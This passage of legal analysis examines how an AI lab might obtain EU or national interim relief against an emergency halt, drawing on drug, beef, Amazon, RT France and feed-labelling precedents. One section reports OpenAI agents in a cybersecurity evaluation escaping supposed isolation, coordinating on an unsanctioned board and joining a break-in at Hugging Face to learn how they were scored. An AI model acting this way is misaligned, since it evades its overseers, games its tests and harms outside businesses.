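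Pfizer appealed, and the President of the Court of Justice upheld one of the two refusals, according to Times Higher Education. His order in *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (1999) applied the rule that those who join a case as supporters have no right to interim protection of their own. The pesticide sellers later lost under the same rule.

### A slimming drug that stayed on sale for 22 months

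Artegodan, a German company that sold the appetite suppressant Tenuate retard, did temporarily overcome a health objection. The drug contained amfepramone. In 1996 the Commission limited treatment with such drugs to three months and required warnings about their risks. In March 2000 it ordered the member states to withdraw them from the market. Artegodan had no other authorised product. It applied for a suspension of the order on 30 March, and the President of the Court of First Instance granted one provisionally on 11 April and confirmed it on 28 June.

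The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH* (2002) quotes his reasoning. He agreed that public health takes precedence, but said a judge must still examine the circumstances when an authority cites health. The Commission had reached very different conclusions from identical data in 1996 and 2000, so it had to show that the 1996 restrictions had proved insufficient, but it had not. It had also known about the risks since 1996, which suggested the withdrawal was not urgent.

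The President granted eight more suspensions to other makers of slimming drugs on almost identical grounds. The Commission appealed against those eight but not against Artegodan's, and in April 2001 the President of the Court of Justice overturned all eight. He found that the lower judge had overlooked the drugs' poor efficacy, a central part of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission's experts put the weight loss from amfepramone at no more than 5.1 kg and said patients quickly regained it. The acceptable risk of a medicine depends on its benefits, so even a slight risk may be too much if the benefits are negligible. The experts also described psychotic reactions, convulsions and a well-known potential for dependence. If the judge suspended the withdrawal, patients might suffer harm that no later judgment could remedy.

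Artegodan was then the only company still allowed to sell amfepramone in Europe. In February 2002 the Court of Justice cancelled its suspension too, 22 months after it began. The Court held that the rulings against the other companies were a change in circumstances, even though no fact about Artegodan had changed. If several labs challenged the same Council regulation, a lab that had won a suspension might similarly lose it because another lab had lost an appeal.

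In November 2002 the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals, holding that a change in expert consensus without new data did not justify them. By then, the eight applicants that had lost their suspensions had gone about 19 months without protection. The Commission appealed and asked for the annulment to be suspended, but the President of the Court of Justice refused for lack of urgency in *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003). Even an authority defending public health therefore has to prove urgency.

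These cases leave a lab one useful argument. If the Commission had known about a model's behaviour for months and responded with milder restrictions, the lab could ask what had changed to justify a halt. The first Artegodan order is a poor precedent for putting a company's survival ahead of health, because the Court of Justice rejected its reasoning.

### How Amazon lost without a safety emergency

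The judge can also find against a company when nobody's health is at stake. On 6 July 2023, Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its duties under the DSA to offer shoppers recommendations that do not use their personal profiles and to compile and publish a register of its advertisements. On 28 July, the Vice-President of the General Court provisionally suspended the decision that imposed both duties.

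In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the General Court of the European Union gave its full ruling on 27 September and granted Amazon only part of what it wanted. The President refused relief on recommendations, partly because Amazon, like ByteDance, had put a figure on a loss it called impossible to quantify. Amazon's estimate was between $500 million and $3.8 billion. He required Amazon to compile the register but did not make it publish the register until the final judgment. He reasoned that a victory would be worthless to Amazon if its competitors had already read its secrets, and that a suspension would only preserve the status quo for a limited period.

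In March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the European Union set this suspension aside because the Commission's right to be heard had been breached, and then decided the request himself. He agreed that Amazon had a prima facie case and that the matter was urgent, since publication would probably cause it serious and irreparable damage, but he still refused the suspension.

He first reasoned that Amazon would still benefit from winning later. It had to update the register continuously, so after an annulment it could take the register down and keep its newer campaigns secret. He then considered how badly publication would hurt the company in the meantime. Amazon did not claim that it might have to close, it had not shown a lasting loss of market share, and advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue. He weighed this against the EU legislators' aim of applying the law to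 the largest platforms as early as possible. A suspension could delay that aim by several years, which was enough to outweigh Amazon's interests even though the Commission had not claimed that the law's aims would be permanently defeated.

The Vice-President also rejected the argument about the status quo. Other very large platforms had to publish their registers, so an exemption for Amazon would have changed the competition between them.

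For a lab, this is in some ways a more worrying precedent than the BSE case, because the Commission did not have to prove a danger to anyone in particular. When seeking to keep a halt in place, it could fail to convince a judge that a model was dangerous and still argue that suspending the halt would delay enforcement of the AI Act. A lab would have two good replies. The first is that a halt could stop most of its work, while Amazon's shop stayed open. The second is that the Vice-President was deferring to the legislators who wrote the advertising rule, but only the Commission would have decided that this model had to stop.

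Amazon's defeat also came late. Between the provisional order and the appeal ruling, it kept its register private for eight months.

### RT France and the urgent broadcasting ban

The Council's ban on RT France resembles an emergency halt more closely, because it came suddenly, without a hearing, and stopped the company's main activity. The Council adopted the ban on 1 March 2022, and on 30 March the President of the General Court refused to suspend it.

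RT France failed first on urgency. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Opération militaire en Ukraine* (2022), a press release on the order, the company predicted "dramatic" economic and human consequences but gave no figures on its finances. It also complained that the Council had damaged its reputation by describing it as a mouthpiece of the Russian state. The President answered that interim relief does not repair damage that has already happened, and that an annulment would be sufficient reparation. Finally, the company argued that silencing a news service does irreparable harm in a democracy. The President found this too general because RT France had not explained how that harm affected the company itself.

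The President then found that the balance of interests also favoured the Council. RT France was defending its employees and finances, while the Council was protecting the member states against disinformation that threatened public order and security, as part of a strategy to end Russia's aggression against Ukraine as quickly as possible. Cabrera Blázquez (2022), in *European Court of Justice rejects RT France's urgent application*, also notes that a court could later assess and compensate the company's losses.

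The court had also expedited the main action. It dismissed the case on 27 July (General Court of the European Union, *Press Release No 132/22*, 2022), four days before the ban's original end date. RT France therefore got its answer unusually fast, but the interim proceedings had not put it back on air in the meantime.

The Commission would certainly cite this case after an AI emergency, but it is weaker support than it looks. The request had already failed on urgency, and the President weighed the interests only as an additional ground. The ban was also one of the EU's responses to a war. A judge might defer less to a halt that followed a software accident, especially if the lab filed the figures that RT France left out.

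### The evidence from the 2026 agent incidents

Until recently, an authority that wanted to stop an AI model for safety reasons would have had to rely mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. It can now cite a more concrete case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents involved, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

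A judge could follow this evidence without knowing how neural networks work. It describes an event, it comes from outside the company, and the victim was a real business. The Commission would compare it with the British scientists' statement of March 1996 and say that loss of control, too, is no longer a theoretical hypothesis. Because the incident began in a test and not in a product on sale, the Commission could also use it to defend a halt to a lab's training or internal testing, arguing that such work can harm outsiders before any release.

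The comparison with BSE has limits, because ten people had an incurable disease in 1996, whereas the agents broke into a company's computers. A lab would say that such harm is serious but repairable. The Commission would answer that the next target might be a hospital or a power grid, and that *Pfizer* allowed the authorities to act on what might happen.

METR's findings also concern one company's agents in one evaluation. To justify halting another lab's model, or a later OpenAI model, the Commission would need evidence connecting the incident to that model. This could be its own test results showing similar behaviour, or documents showing that the lab isolated its agents in the same inadequate way. Against Anthropic, the Commission could start with evidence about the model that gained access to three outside organisations.

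The lab's own conduct would probably also be part of the evidence. If a lab responsibly paused its experiments or warned the public after an accident, the Commission could cite this against it, as the Court did with the British government's measures. Saying nothing would be worse, because a lab that concealed an accident would struggle to persuade a judge to rely on its promises of good behaviour during a suspension.

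The age of the evidence would also matter. If the Commission ordered a halt in early 2027 because of events in July 2026, the lab would argue that the matter could not be urgent if the Commission had waited half a year. The Commission would need something newer, such as a more capable model or answers to its information requests that revealed a continuing weakness.

### What the lab could say in reply

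#### The risk is speculative

A lab might argue that an accident is possible but very unlikely. Suppose that a 90-day halt would cost the lab €2 billion, and that experts see a 1-in-1,000 chance that suspending the halt for those 90 days would lead to an accident costing €500 billion. The expected cost of suspending the halt is then €500 million, a quarter of the cost of keeping it. Someone who compared only these figures would suspend the halt.

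The judges in the BSE and antibiotics cases asked instead whether they could rule out a grave harm to health. When they could not, they gave health priority over money. Under that approach, the lab would lose even if the chance of such harm were 1 in 1,000, and perhaps if it were much lower. There are decent reasons for this approach, since nobody could reliably estimate the probability of an AI accident within a few weeks, and a court will not readily put a price on deaths. But nobody can completely rule out most risks, so if an authority only had to mention a risk, it would always win. The final *Pfizer* judgment limits this somewhat by excluding purely hypothetical risks.

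A lab should therefore focus its application on the evidence rather than on the probability of harm. It could show that the dangerous behaviour came from a tool it has since removed, or that outside testers could not reproduce the behaviour in the current version.

A lab could also draw on the slimming-drug cases, in which the Court of Justice accepted little risk from amfepramone because the drug did patients so little good. The lab could argue that a model which helps doctors diagnose patients or engineers find security holes justifies more risk. A judge would not have to accept this argument, since the principle comes from medicines legislation, but it is more promising than an appeal to the lab's revenue.

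#### Competitors abroad will carry on

The lab would also argue that if American and Chinese competitors continue the same work, a halt in Europe harms only the lab and leaves Europeans facing almost the same risk.

This argument is more likely to persuade a minister than a judge. Danger from other companies does not make the lab's own model safer, and the Commission cannot be expected to act against all of them before it halts one lab. The United Kingdom made a similar argument in 1996, when it complained that other countries also had BSE. The Court replied that 97.9% of the reported cases in Europe were British. If one lab had caused most of the known incidents, the Commission would answer in a similar way.

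The argument is stronger when competitors are selling comparable models in Europe. Amazon lost partly because a suspension would have freed it from rules that bound its competitors. A lab under an individual halt could argue that its situation is the opposite, because the halt distorts competition and a suspension would restore equal treatment. It would need test results showing that the other models behave just as badly, and the Commission might then use those results to open cases against its competitors.

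A lab might also accuse the Commission of protecting European AI companies. The United Kingdom similarly claimed that the Commission wanted to calm consumers and save the beef market, and quoted public statements by the agriculture commissioner. In its final judgment, however, the Court of Justice found that concern about transmission to humans had prompted the ban. A lab would need stronger evidence of a hidden motive than a commissioner's public statements.

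#### Users depend on the model

Harm to users is probably the lab's best argument, because the halt itself can endanger people's safety. The argument is weak if users would lose only money or convenience, since the threat to tens of thousands of British jobs did not outweigh the risk to health. But suppose that 40 hospitals use the model to sort emergency scans and would need two months to install a replacement. The halt might then delay some patients' diagnoses, and no later judgment could undo that either.

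The lab would have to prove this with statements from the hospitals about their replacement plans and how long they could manage without the model. It could also invite the hospitals to join the case. The Commission would reply that a hospital should not depend on a single supplier, and that the Commission could exempt medical users from the halt. By offering that exemption, the Commission would partly concede the lab's point, since it would be admitting that the halt was too broad.

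The argument does nothing for a new training run. No hospital depends on a model that does not exist yet.

### Relief that stops short of a full suspension

A judge who would never allow a dangerous model to run without restrictions might still grant partial relief. The September 2023 order in Amazon's case did this by dividing the contested duty and suspending only the part that would cause irreparable damage. Amazon lost that suspension on appeal, but the appeal court did not question the judge's power to divide the duty.

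The lab has to ask for any narrower relief at the start. Amazon did not ask for 28 days to comply until the appeal, and the Vice-President rejected the request as inadmissible because it was new. In its 1996 application, which is a better model, Britain asked first for the suspension of most of the export ban, then for seven narrower exceptions, and finally for whatever other measures the Court thought appropriate.

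| Relief | What the lab keeps | Likely condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Weights, checkpoints and data | Offline storage with recorded access | Good |
| Existing services continue | Current customers | No new features, no autonomous agents | Fair for essential users, low for others |
| Monitored work | Some training or testing | Outside monitor with power to stop the run | Low without the Commission's agreement |

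#### Preserving the model

If the Commission ordered a lab to delete a model's weights, the basic comparison would, unusually, favour the lab, because deletion is permanent and the Commission could order it again if it won the main action. A judge could suspend the deletion and leave the ban on use in force. The same reasoning supports delaying a halt by a few hours so that the lab can save a training run. The Commission's main objection would be the risk of theft, because stolen weights are beyond anyone's control. The lab could answer this objection by storing the weights offline and recording who had access. The judge might also forbid the lab to delete its logs, which both sides would need as evidence.

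#### Keeping existing services running

The judge could let existing services continue while new training stops. This would protect the hospitals and most of the lab's income, and it makes sense if the danger comes from a new model. If the danger is that customers can use the current model to attack computer networks, the judge should instead suspend supply and let research continue in isolation. A lab that asked to resume the wrong activity would be asking the judge to allow what worried the Commission.

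Narrower interim relief would cover only named users, or only the functions that did not cause the alarm. Relief is easier to justify for a chatbot that answers doctors' questions than for agents that can run code on the open internet.

The lab must prove that the safe part is separate. The exceptions requested by the United Kingdom failed on this point. It had asked to export beef from herds without BSE, but its farms had not recorded their animals' movements well enough. In 11,000 cases, nobody could identify which herd an infected animal came from. In September 1995, 48% of slaughterhouses had not fully complied with the safety rules. The Court therefore could not tell the safe beef from the rest. A lab with incomplete records of what its agents did, and of which models shared code or data, would have the same difficulty.

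#### Working under outside monitoring

The most ambitious request would be to resume the halted work under supervision. The BSE case offers a partial precedent, though it came from the Commission, not the judges. On 11 June 1996, while the case was pending, the Commission lifted the ban on bull semen and agreed to let exports of gelatin and tallow restart under conditions. Producers had to use approved methods in plants under official veterinary control and label their goods. Exports could resume only after Commission inspectors had visited, on a date the Commission would set.

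In an AI case, a judge might allow a training run on computers without an internet connection, provided an outside evaluator watched the logs and could stop the run. The lab would report to the Commission every two weeks, as the United Kingdom had to do on its BSE measures. METR's findings suggest that a sceptical judge would first ask whether the computers were really isolated, because OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated too. The lab's assurance would not be enough, so the evaluator would have to test the isolation before the work resumed.

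Judges sometimes insist on safeguards for the other side. In *Tsimenta Chalkidos v Commission* (1995), which involved a heavily indebted company, the Court of First Instance considered guarantees necessary to protect the Community's finances. A bank guarantee is simple, and a judge can check whether it exists. But designing a monitoring system for a frontier model within a few weeks would require technical choices that a judge would much rather leave to the Commission.

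The lab should therefore arrive with a finished plan, an evaluator who has already agreed to do the work, and if possible some sign that the Commission could accept the arrangement. It could request a hearing and suggest that the judge ask the Commission which conditions would make the work safe enough until the judgment. If the Commission named some, the judge could adopt them without having to devise any. If the Commission said that none would be enough, it would have to explain why, and a weak explanation would help the lab argue that the halt was disproportionate.

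## When a national court may suspend a measure that rests on EU law

If the Council paused large training runs by regulation and left national authorities to issue the stop orders, a lab in Munich would challenge its order in a German court. The lab might argue that the regulation itself was invalid, but only the Court of Justice can declare an EU regulation invalid, and its ruling might take two years. EU law therefore allows the national court to suspend the national order in the meantime, on conditions that the Court of Justice set in cases about sugar and bananas.

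### Why a national judge cannot strike down an EU act

In 1980 and 1981 Foto-Frost, a German wholesaler, bought East German binoculars from companies in Denmark and the United Kingdom. West German customs let them in free of duty, as it did with goods traded directly between the two German states, but later objected that the binoculars had come through other countries. In 1983 the Commission decided that Germany had to collect the duty, about DM 64,000. A tax court in Hamburg doubted that this decision was valid and asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could declare it invalid.

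The Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) that a national court cannot declare an EU act invalid. It may examine the act and reject the arguments against it, because the act then stays in force. But if national courts could also declare EU acts invalid, the same act might be void in one member state and binding in another. The Court added that the treaty gave it the exclusive power to annul EU acts, and that the institutions can defend their acts before it. Foto-Frost still won, because the Court itself declared the Commission's decision invalid.

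*Foto-Frost* widened the duty to make a preliminary reference, in which a national court pauses its case and sends a question on EU law to the Court of Justice. Under what is now Article 267 TFEU, courts of last resort must refer such questions, while lower courts may usually choose whether to. Since the ruling, a lower court that believes an EU act is invalid must also refer, because it cannot declare the act invalid itself.

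The Court left open whether interim relief needed an exception. The Hamburg court had already suspended the customs demand in September 1983, four years before the ruling.

### Sugar and bananas

The Court of Justice created the exception in *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen AG v Hauptzollamt Itzehoe* (1991). Two German sugar producers were contesting demands from customs offices for a special levy to cover losses in the sugar sector. The levy came from an EU regulation whose validity was in doubt. Tax courts in Hamburg and Düsseldorf referred the cases to the Court.

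The Court of Justice held that a national court may suspend a national measure based on an EU regulation. A company has the right to challenge the regulation, but that right would protect it much less if the measure took full effect while the Court was deciding whether the regulation was valid. The EU courts can suspend an EU act when a company challenges it directly, so national courts needed a corresponding power. But the conditions for suspension had to be the same in every member state.

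In the next case, a company needed more than a suspension. On 1 July 1993 the EU replaced its members' separate banana import rules with a common quota. Importers of bananas from outside the EU and its traditional partner countries paid 100 ecus per tonne within the quota and 850 ecus outside it. Atlanta, a German group that had long imported such bananas, considered its share of the quota too small. Suspending the allocation would have left it with no licences. In December 1993 an administrative court in Frankfurt therefore ordered the German authorities to issue extra licences at the lower rate. If Atlanta lost its case, the authorities could deduct the extra bananas from its 1994 quota.

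In *Atlanta Fruchthandelsgesellschaft mbH and others v Bundesamt für Ernährung und Forstwirtschaft* (1995), the Court of Justice held that national courts may order positive interim measures on the same conditions as a suspension. Spain and Italy had objected that such measures would disrupt EU law more than a suspension would. The Court replied that positive measures are not inherently more disruptive, and that the national judge must in any case weigh the consequences of any relief.

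If a regulation required a permit for large training runs, a national court could order the authority to issue a lab a provisional one.

### The conditions for relief

Under the *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* conditions, a national court may grant interim relief only if:

1. it has serious doubts about the validity of the EU act;
2. it refers the question of validity to the Court of Justice, unless that question is already pending there;
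3. relief is urgent, because the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage;
4. it takes due account of the EU's interest;
5. it respects what the EU courts have already decided.

To show serious doubts, the judge must explain in the interim order why the Court of Justice should find the act invalid. The judge must also allow for the discretion that EU institutions have in the field.

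The relief is temporary because the national court must end it if the Court of Justice, in answering the reference, finds nothing wrong with the act. The Court of Justice cannot order interim measures itself while it considers a reference, so a lab refused relief by the national court could appeal only within the national system. The authority can also appeal against a suspension if national law allows it. In *Krüger* (1997), the Court of Justice held that a national court which has suspended a measure and referred the question may still grant leave to appeal against the suspension.

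Urgency means much the same as in the General Court, including the rule on financial loss. The damage must occur before the Court of Justice can rule on validity, and the judge must consider the particular applicant's circumstances.

To take account of the EU's interest, the judge must first ask whether the act would lose all effectiveness if it did not apply immediately. The Court of Justice added in *Atlanta* that the judge must also consider the cumulative effect if many other courts granted similar relief, and whether the applicant's situation differs from that of its competitors. If relief creates a financial risk for the EU, the judge must be able to require security, such as a deposit. For example, a company that avoided paying the sugar levy for two years might be insolvent by the time it lost its case.

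The duty to respect existing rulings weakened Atlanta's position. In June 1993 the Court of Justice had refused Germany's request for interim relief against the banana rules, and in October 1994 it upheld them. After that, a national court could protect an importer only on grounds of invalidity that the Court had not already rejected. Even before a final judgment, a national court must accept the Court's earlier findings on irreparable damage unless the applicant shows that its situation is different. It must also accept the Court's assessment of the EU's interest.

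### Animal feed recipes and windfall profits

The fullest example of a national judge applying these conditions comes from England. After the BSE crisis and a scandal over dioxins in food, the EU adopted a directive requiring makers of animal feed to state the percentage of each ingredient on the label, with a tolerance of 15%. Customers could also ask for the exact percentages. The manufacturers said this would reveal their recipes to competitors.

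Mondaq's *EU Requirement to List Ingredients of Animal Feed Stuffs* (2004) describes how Mr Justice Davis suspended the English version of the EU rules on 6 October 2003. He doubted that listing percentages protected anyone's health, and quoted a European commissioner who had told the Parliament that exact quantities "have a commercial value but are not linked to health protection". He thought a judge assessing damage could consider whether a financial loss was easy to quantify. He found that the rules threatened all the companies' market shares and some companies' existence, and that disclosing the recipes would be irreversible.

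Two features of the application helped the companies. The English rules had not yet taken effect, so suspending them preserved the existing situation. The companies also asked for little, since they were willing to list their ingredients by name and in order of weight. The judge suspended only the duties to disclose percentages. A lab could likewise accept inspections and reporting duties and ask the judge to suspend only the order to stop.

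Twenty-six months later, the Court of Justice ruled partly for the manufacturers in *Fratelli Martini & Cargill* (2005), usually known as *ABNA*. It held that the duty to disclose exact percentages was invalid because it went far beyond what health protection required, but that the percentages on the label were lawful. They could help authorities find contaminated feed quickly, as had happened in Denmark in 2004, when a high percentage of maize in one feed pointed to the likely source of a carcinogenic toxin in milk. An opponent of relief for a lab would certainly point out that Mr Justice Davis had therefore suspended a valid health rule along with an invalid one.

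A more recent German case is closer to an AI halt in one respect, because it concerned an emergency regulation under Article 122 TFEU. In 2022 the Council used that article to impose a temporary levy on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies. One company paid the German version of the levy for 2022, challenged it, and won a provisional refund from the tax court in Cologne in December 2024. Germany's highest tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof, upheld that relief in *Aufhebung der Vollziehung eines EU-Energiekrisenbeitrags* (2025).

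According to PwC's *Stay of execution of EU energy crisis contribution*, the judges cited *Zuckerfabrik* and found serious doubts because several questions about the regulation were already pending in Luxembourg, including whether Article 122 allowed the levy. This is a generous reading of "serious doubts", since it lets a judge rely heavily on other courts having asked the same question.

The Cologne court also applied the damage requirement leniently. PwC's *Verfassungsrechtliche Zweifel am EU-Energiekrisenbeitrag (sog. Übergewinnsteuer)* reports that the court could not establish a concrete threat to the company's survival, yet ordered the refund without requiring security. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that financial loss is normally reparable.

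A court is unlikely to be as generous to a lab. Germany can collect the levy later if the company loses, so suspending it does little harm. But if a court suspends a halt and the lab finishes its training run, a later ruling against the lab would come too late to stop the run.

### Where a national court's power ends

A national judge cannot act in place of an EU institution that has not acted. T. Port, another German banana importer, received a very small quota because the EU calculated it from years in which a Colombian supplier had broken its contract. The company faced bankruptcy. After Germany's constitutional court intervened, an administrative court in Hesse gave Port licences for another 2,500 tonnes. The EU regulation allowed the Commission to adopt special rules for hardship cases, but the Commission had not done so.

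In *T. Port GmbH & Co. KG v Bundesanstalt für Landwirtschaft und Ernährung* (1996), the Court of Justice held that national courts could not grant interim relief while the Commission had yet to act. A national court can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid, but the treaty gives it no way to ask whether an institution has unlawfully failed to act. Port had to request a decision from the Commission and, if none came, sue in the EU courts, which could order interim measures.

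If the Council's regulation let the Commission exempt medical research from the pause, a German court could not provisionally grant a lab an exemption while the Commission considered the lab's request. The court could still suspend the stop order if it had serious doubts about the regulation as a whole.

National authorities have no power to suspend EU rules by themselves. In the Netherlands, the public body that regulated animal feed wanted to withdraw the labelling rules after the English judge had suspended them. The Dutch minister refused because only a court could decide this. The Court of Justice agreed in *ABNA*, reasoning that an authority generally lacks a court's independence and impartiality and might not hear both sides before deciding. The Court did not accept the argument that going to court wasted time, since national courts can usually rule on interim relief very quickly.

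A German ministry that wanted to protect a local lab therefore could not itself suspend the Council's pause in Germany. It might enforce the pause slowly, but the Commission could sue Germany for that.

### When the national order itself breaches EU law

If a lab accepts that the regulation is valid but argues that the national authority broke EU law, national law mostly sets the conditions for interim relief.

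In *Regina v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame* (1990), Spanish-controlled fishing companies argued that a 1988 British law on the registration of fishing boats breached their EU rights. A rule of English law barred courts from granting an interim injunction against the Crown. The Court of Justice held that a national court must set aside a national rule if that rule is the only thing preventing it from granting interim relief to protect EU rights.

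In *Unibet* (2007), a betting company challenged Swedish restrictions on advertising its services. The Court of Justice held that national criteria govern interim relief in such cases, within two limits. The criteria must be no less favourable than those for similar domestic claims (the principle of equivalence), and they must not make interim protection practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain (the principle of effectiveness).

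| | Lab attacks the EU regulation | Lab attacks the national order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical argument | The Council had no power to pause training | The authority overestimated the size of the run |
| Conditions | *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* | National law, within the *Unibet* limits |
| Reference to Luxembourg | Necessary for relief | Usually optional in a lower court |

A lab can make both arguments in the same application, but it should usually start with the authority's mistake, because the judge can then grant relief without questioning an EU regulation. German courts did something similar for the owners of a damaged oil tanker in the Baltic Sea. According to PwC's *No confiscation and utilization of damaged oil tanker and its cargo*, customs had ordered the confiscation and sale of the ship and its cargo under EU customs law and a German statute. In November 2025, the Bundesfinanzhof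 upheld the suspension because it had reasonable doubts about the legality of the confiscation.

### A Munich lab under a Council pause

Suppose that on 1 March the Council adopts an emergency regulation pausing all training runs above a set amount of computing power for six months. It requires national authorities to identify these runs and order labs to stop them. On 8 March a German authority serves an order on a lab in Munich, and the lab asks the local administrative court to suspend the order. The authority has measured the run correctly, so the lab has to contest the validity of the regulation. The *TWD* rule should not prevent this, because the lab had no clear right to challenge it directly in the General Court.

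The lab could probably raise serious doubts. It could argue that Article 122 is an economic power and point out that judges in several countries have already questioned the Council's use of the article for the energy levy. The Court of Justice's *Hearings* lists the Belgian, Irish and Italian levy cases for hearing on 9 June 2026. A judgment upholding the levy would weaken the lab's argument but might not defeat it, because a levy on energy profits is more obviously linked to the economic situation than a pause in AI training. A complaint that the pause was disproportionate would be weaker, since the judge would have to respect the Council's discretion in a complex and urgent matter.

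The Munich judge would then have to refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice. The lab's lawyers could help by drafting the questions and the reasons for invalidity, since the judge also needs those reasons for the interim order.

To establish urgency, the lab would have to show that the pause would cause irreparable damage before the Court of Justice ruled. The English reference in *ABNA* took more than two years, so all the damage from a six-month pause would occur before a ruling. A judge who followed Mr Justice Davis might accept that a lost research lead is irreparable because it is hard to price. A stricter judge would treat it as a financial loss.

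The EU's interest would be the hardest condition to satisfy. If the judge suspended the order until the Court of Justice ruled, the six months would end before the ruling and the pause would never apply to this lab, so the interim order would in practice decide the case. The lab might offer to pause for six months later if the Court upheld the regulation, much as the importers in *Atlanta* would have given up part of the next year's quota if they lost. This would be fairer to the lab's competitors, but it would not address a danger that the Council thought existed in March.

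The Munich judge would be more likely to grant narrow relief. The lab might get time to save the model, or even an exemption if it showed that it was training a weather model that could not write code or act as an agent. Such a run would pose little of the danger the regulation is meant to prevent, and exempting it would not help developers of general-purpose models escape the pause.

#### Can the reference go faster?

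The Court of Justice has two faster procedures for references. Its urgent procedure covers only the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes asylum, criminal cooperation and cross-border child custody. It would not cover a pause in AI training.

The expedited procedure has no such limit. The national court can request it, and the President of the Court of Justice can grant it if the nature of the case requires a quick decision. A company's financial interest is not normally enough, so the lab would do better to argue that the regulation affected AI research across the EU and would expire before an ordinary judgment. The Council might support the request because it would also want the uncertainty to end.

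In *Jippes* (2001), a Dutch court questioned the EU's ban on preventive vaccination during the foot-and-mouth epidemic. The Court of Justice expedited the reference and upheld the ban in about eleven weeks. At that speed, a reference sent from Munich on 20 March would produce a judgment in early June, with almost three months of the pause left, so the lab could still benefit from winning. But a judge who expected an answer by June would have less reason to suspend the order in March.

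### Could courts in different countries disagree?

The conditions for suspension are the same across the EU, but national law governs how a company applies and how the court examines its request. Judges can also disagree about how serious a doubt about the EU act's validity is, or how much a research lead is worth. The Court of Justice does not hear appeals against national interim orders, so if a German judge is more lenient than a French one, it can correct the difference only when it answers a reference from a national court.

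A suspension also covers only the order before the judge. If the lab had computing clusters in Munich and Stockholm, it would receive two orders, and a German suspension would not affect the Swedish one. The lab could then move its run to Munich if it had enough processors there. Competitors with clusters only in Sweden would remain halted under the same regulation.

In the animal feed cases, English, Italian and Dutch courts suspended the rules between October 2003 and April 2004, mostly following one another. Mr Justice Davis knew of similar applications in France, Italy, Scotland and Northern Ireland and granted relief anyway. The industry association in the Dutch case cited the English reference to support its own request. An early reference makes it easier for the next judge to find serious doubts, as it did in the German levy case, even though each further suspension does more damage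 to the EU's rules. Even the first judge is supposed to consider that damage, by asking what would happen if many other courts did the same.

Suspensions by only a few courts might be enough to undermine an AI pause. Thousands of companies make animal feed, but perhaps five or ten labs would have a training run in the EU above the threshold. Suspending the regulation for three of them could remove much of its effect and put pressure on judges to do the same for the rest, whose competitors would be training again. A judge who took this cumulative effect seriously would therefore have a strong reason to refuse even the first request, unless the lab could show why granting it would not lead to suspensions for the others.

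If a member state challenged the AI regulation directly and asked the Court of Justice to suspend it, a refusal would limit what every national judge could do, even before the Court had answered any reference. A government that opposed the pause could therefore harm the labs it wanted to help by suing early with weak evidence.

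## How national courts handle urgent challenges to purely national halts

If a national authority halts a lab with an order that isn't based on an EU regulation, national law sets the conditions for interim relief, within the limits set by *Unibet*. For example, the French prime minister might block a chatbot during riots, or police in Bavaria might cut the power to a data centre.

The procedures vary more than a lab might expect:

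| Country and procedure | Who decides | Deadline for the ruling | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, référé-liberté | Usually one judge | 48 hours | To the Conseil d'État within 15 days |
| France, référé-suspension | Usually one judge | None | To the Conseil d'État within 15 days, on points of law |
| Germany, section 80(5) | Usually three judges | None | To the higher administrative court within two weeks |
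| Ireland, stay | One High Court judge | None | To the Court of Appeal, or exceptionally straight to the Supreme Court |
| Italy, privacy orders | One civil judge | None | None against the interim ruling |
| Italy, most other orders | An administrative court, or its president alone in extreme urgency | None | To the Consiglio di Stato within 30 days of service |
| Netherlands, provisional relief | One judge | None | None in administrative cases |

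### France

In France, a company would ordinarily apply for a référé-suspension under Article L.521-1 of the code of administrative justice. It must also bring an action to annul the order, and show that the matter is urgent and that there is serious doubt about the order's legality. In *Confédération nationale des radios libres* (2001), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that a case can be urgent even if the harm is purely financial and money could later repair it. A lab that would fail in the General Court because of the rule on financial loss would therefore have a better chance in France. The judge also considers the public interest in keeping the order in force.

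The faster route is the référé-liberté, under Article L.521-2, which does not require a main action. The judge can order any measure needed to protect a fundamental freedom from a serious and manifestly illegal infringement. French courts treat freedom of enterprise as such a freedom, so companies can use the procedure. But an unsettled legal question, which is enough for a prima facie case in the General Court, is usually a reason to refuse relief in a référé-liberté case, because a halt of doubtful legality is not manifestly illegal.

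#### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

The closest French case to an emergency halt of an AI service comes from New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. On 13 May 2024 riots broke out there over a reform of voting rights. The next day the prime minister decided to block TikTok, where content encouraging violence was spreading fast, and the block took effect on 15 May. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, applied for a référé-liberté on 17 May, as did the Ligue des droits de l'homme and three individuals, but TikTok did not.

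The judge held a hearing on 21 May and refused the requests on 23 May, according to the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 23 mai 2024* (2024). Even the 48-hour procedure took six days, partly because the judge gave the parties an extra day after the hearing to submit material.

The applicants lost because they did not show urgency. They argued that blocking a whole social network was so serious that the judge should presume urgency, and gave no evidence of why they needed relief within days. The judge answered that interference with a fundamental freedom does not by itself make a case urgent. The block covered only one network, and the government had promised to lift it as soon as the unrest ended. The government argued that the block had helped to reduce tensions.

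The prime minister lifted the block on 29 May, two weeks after it took effect. La Quadrature du Net complains in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that TikTok stayed inaccessible for more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended, although the judge had relied on the promise of a quick end.

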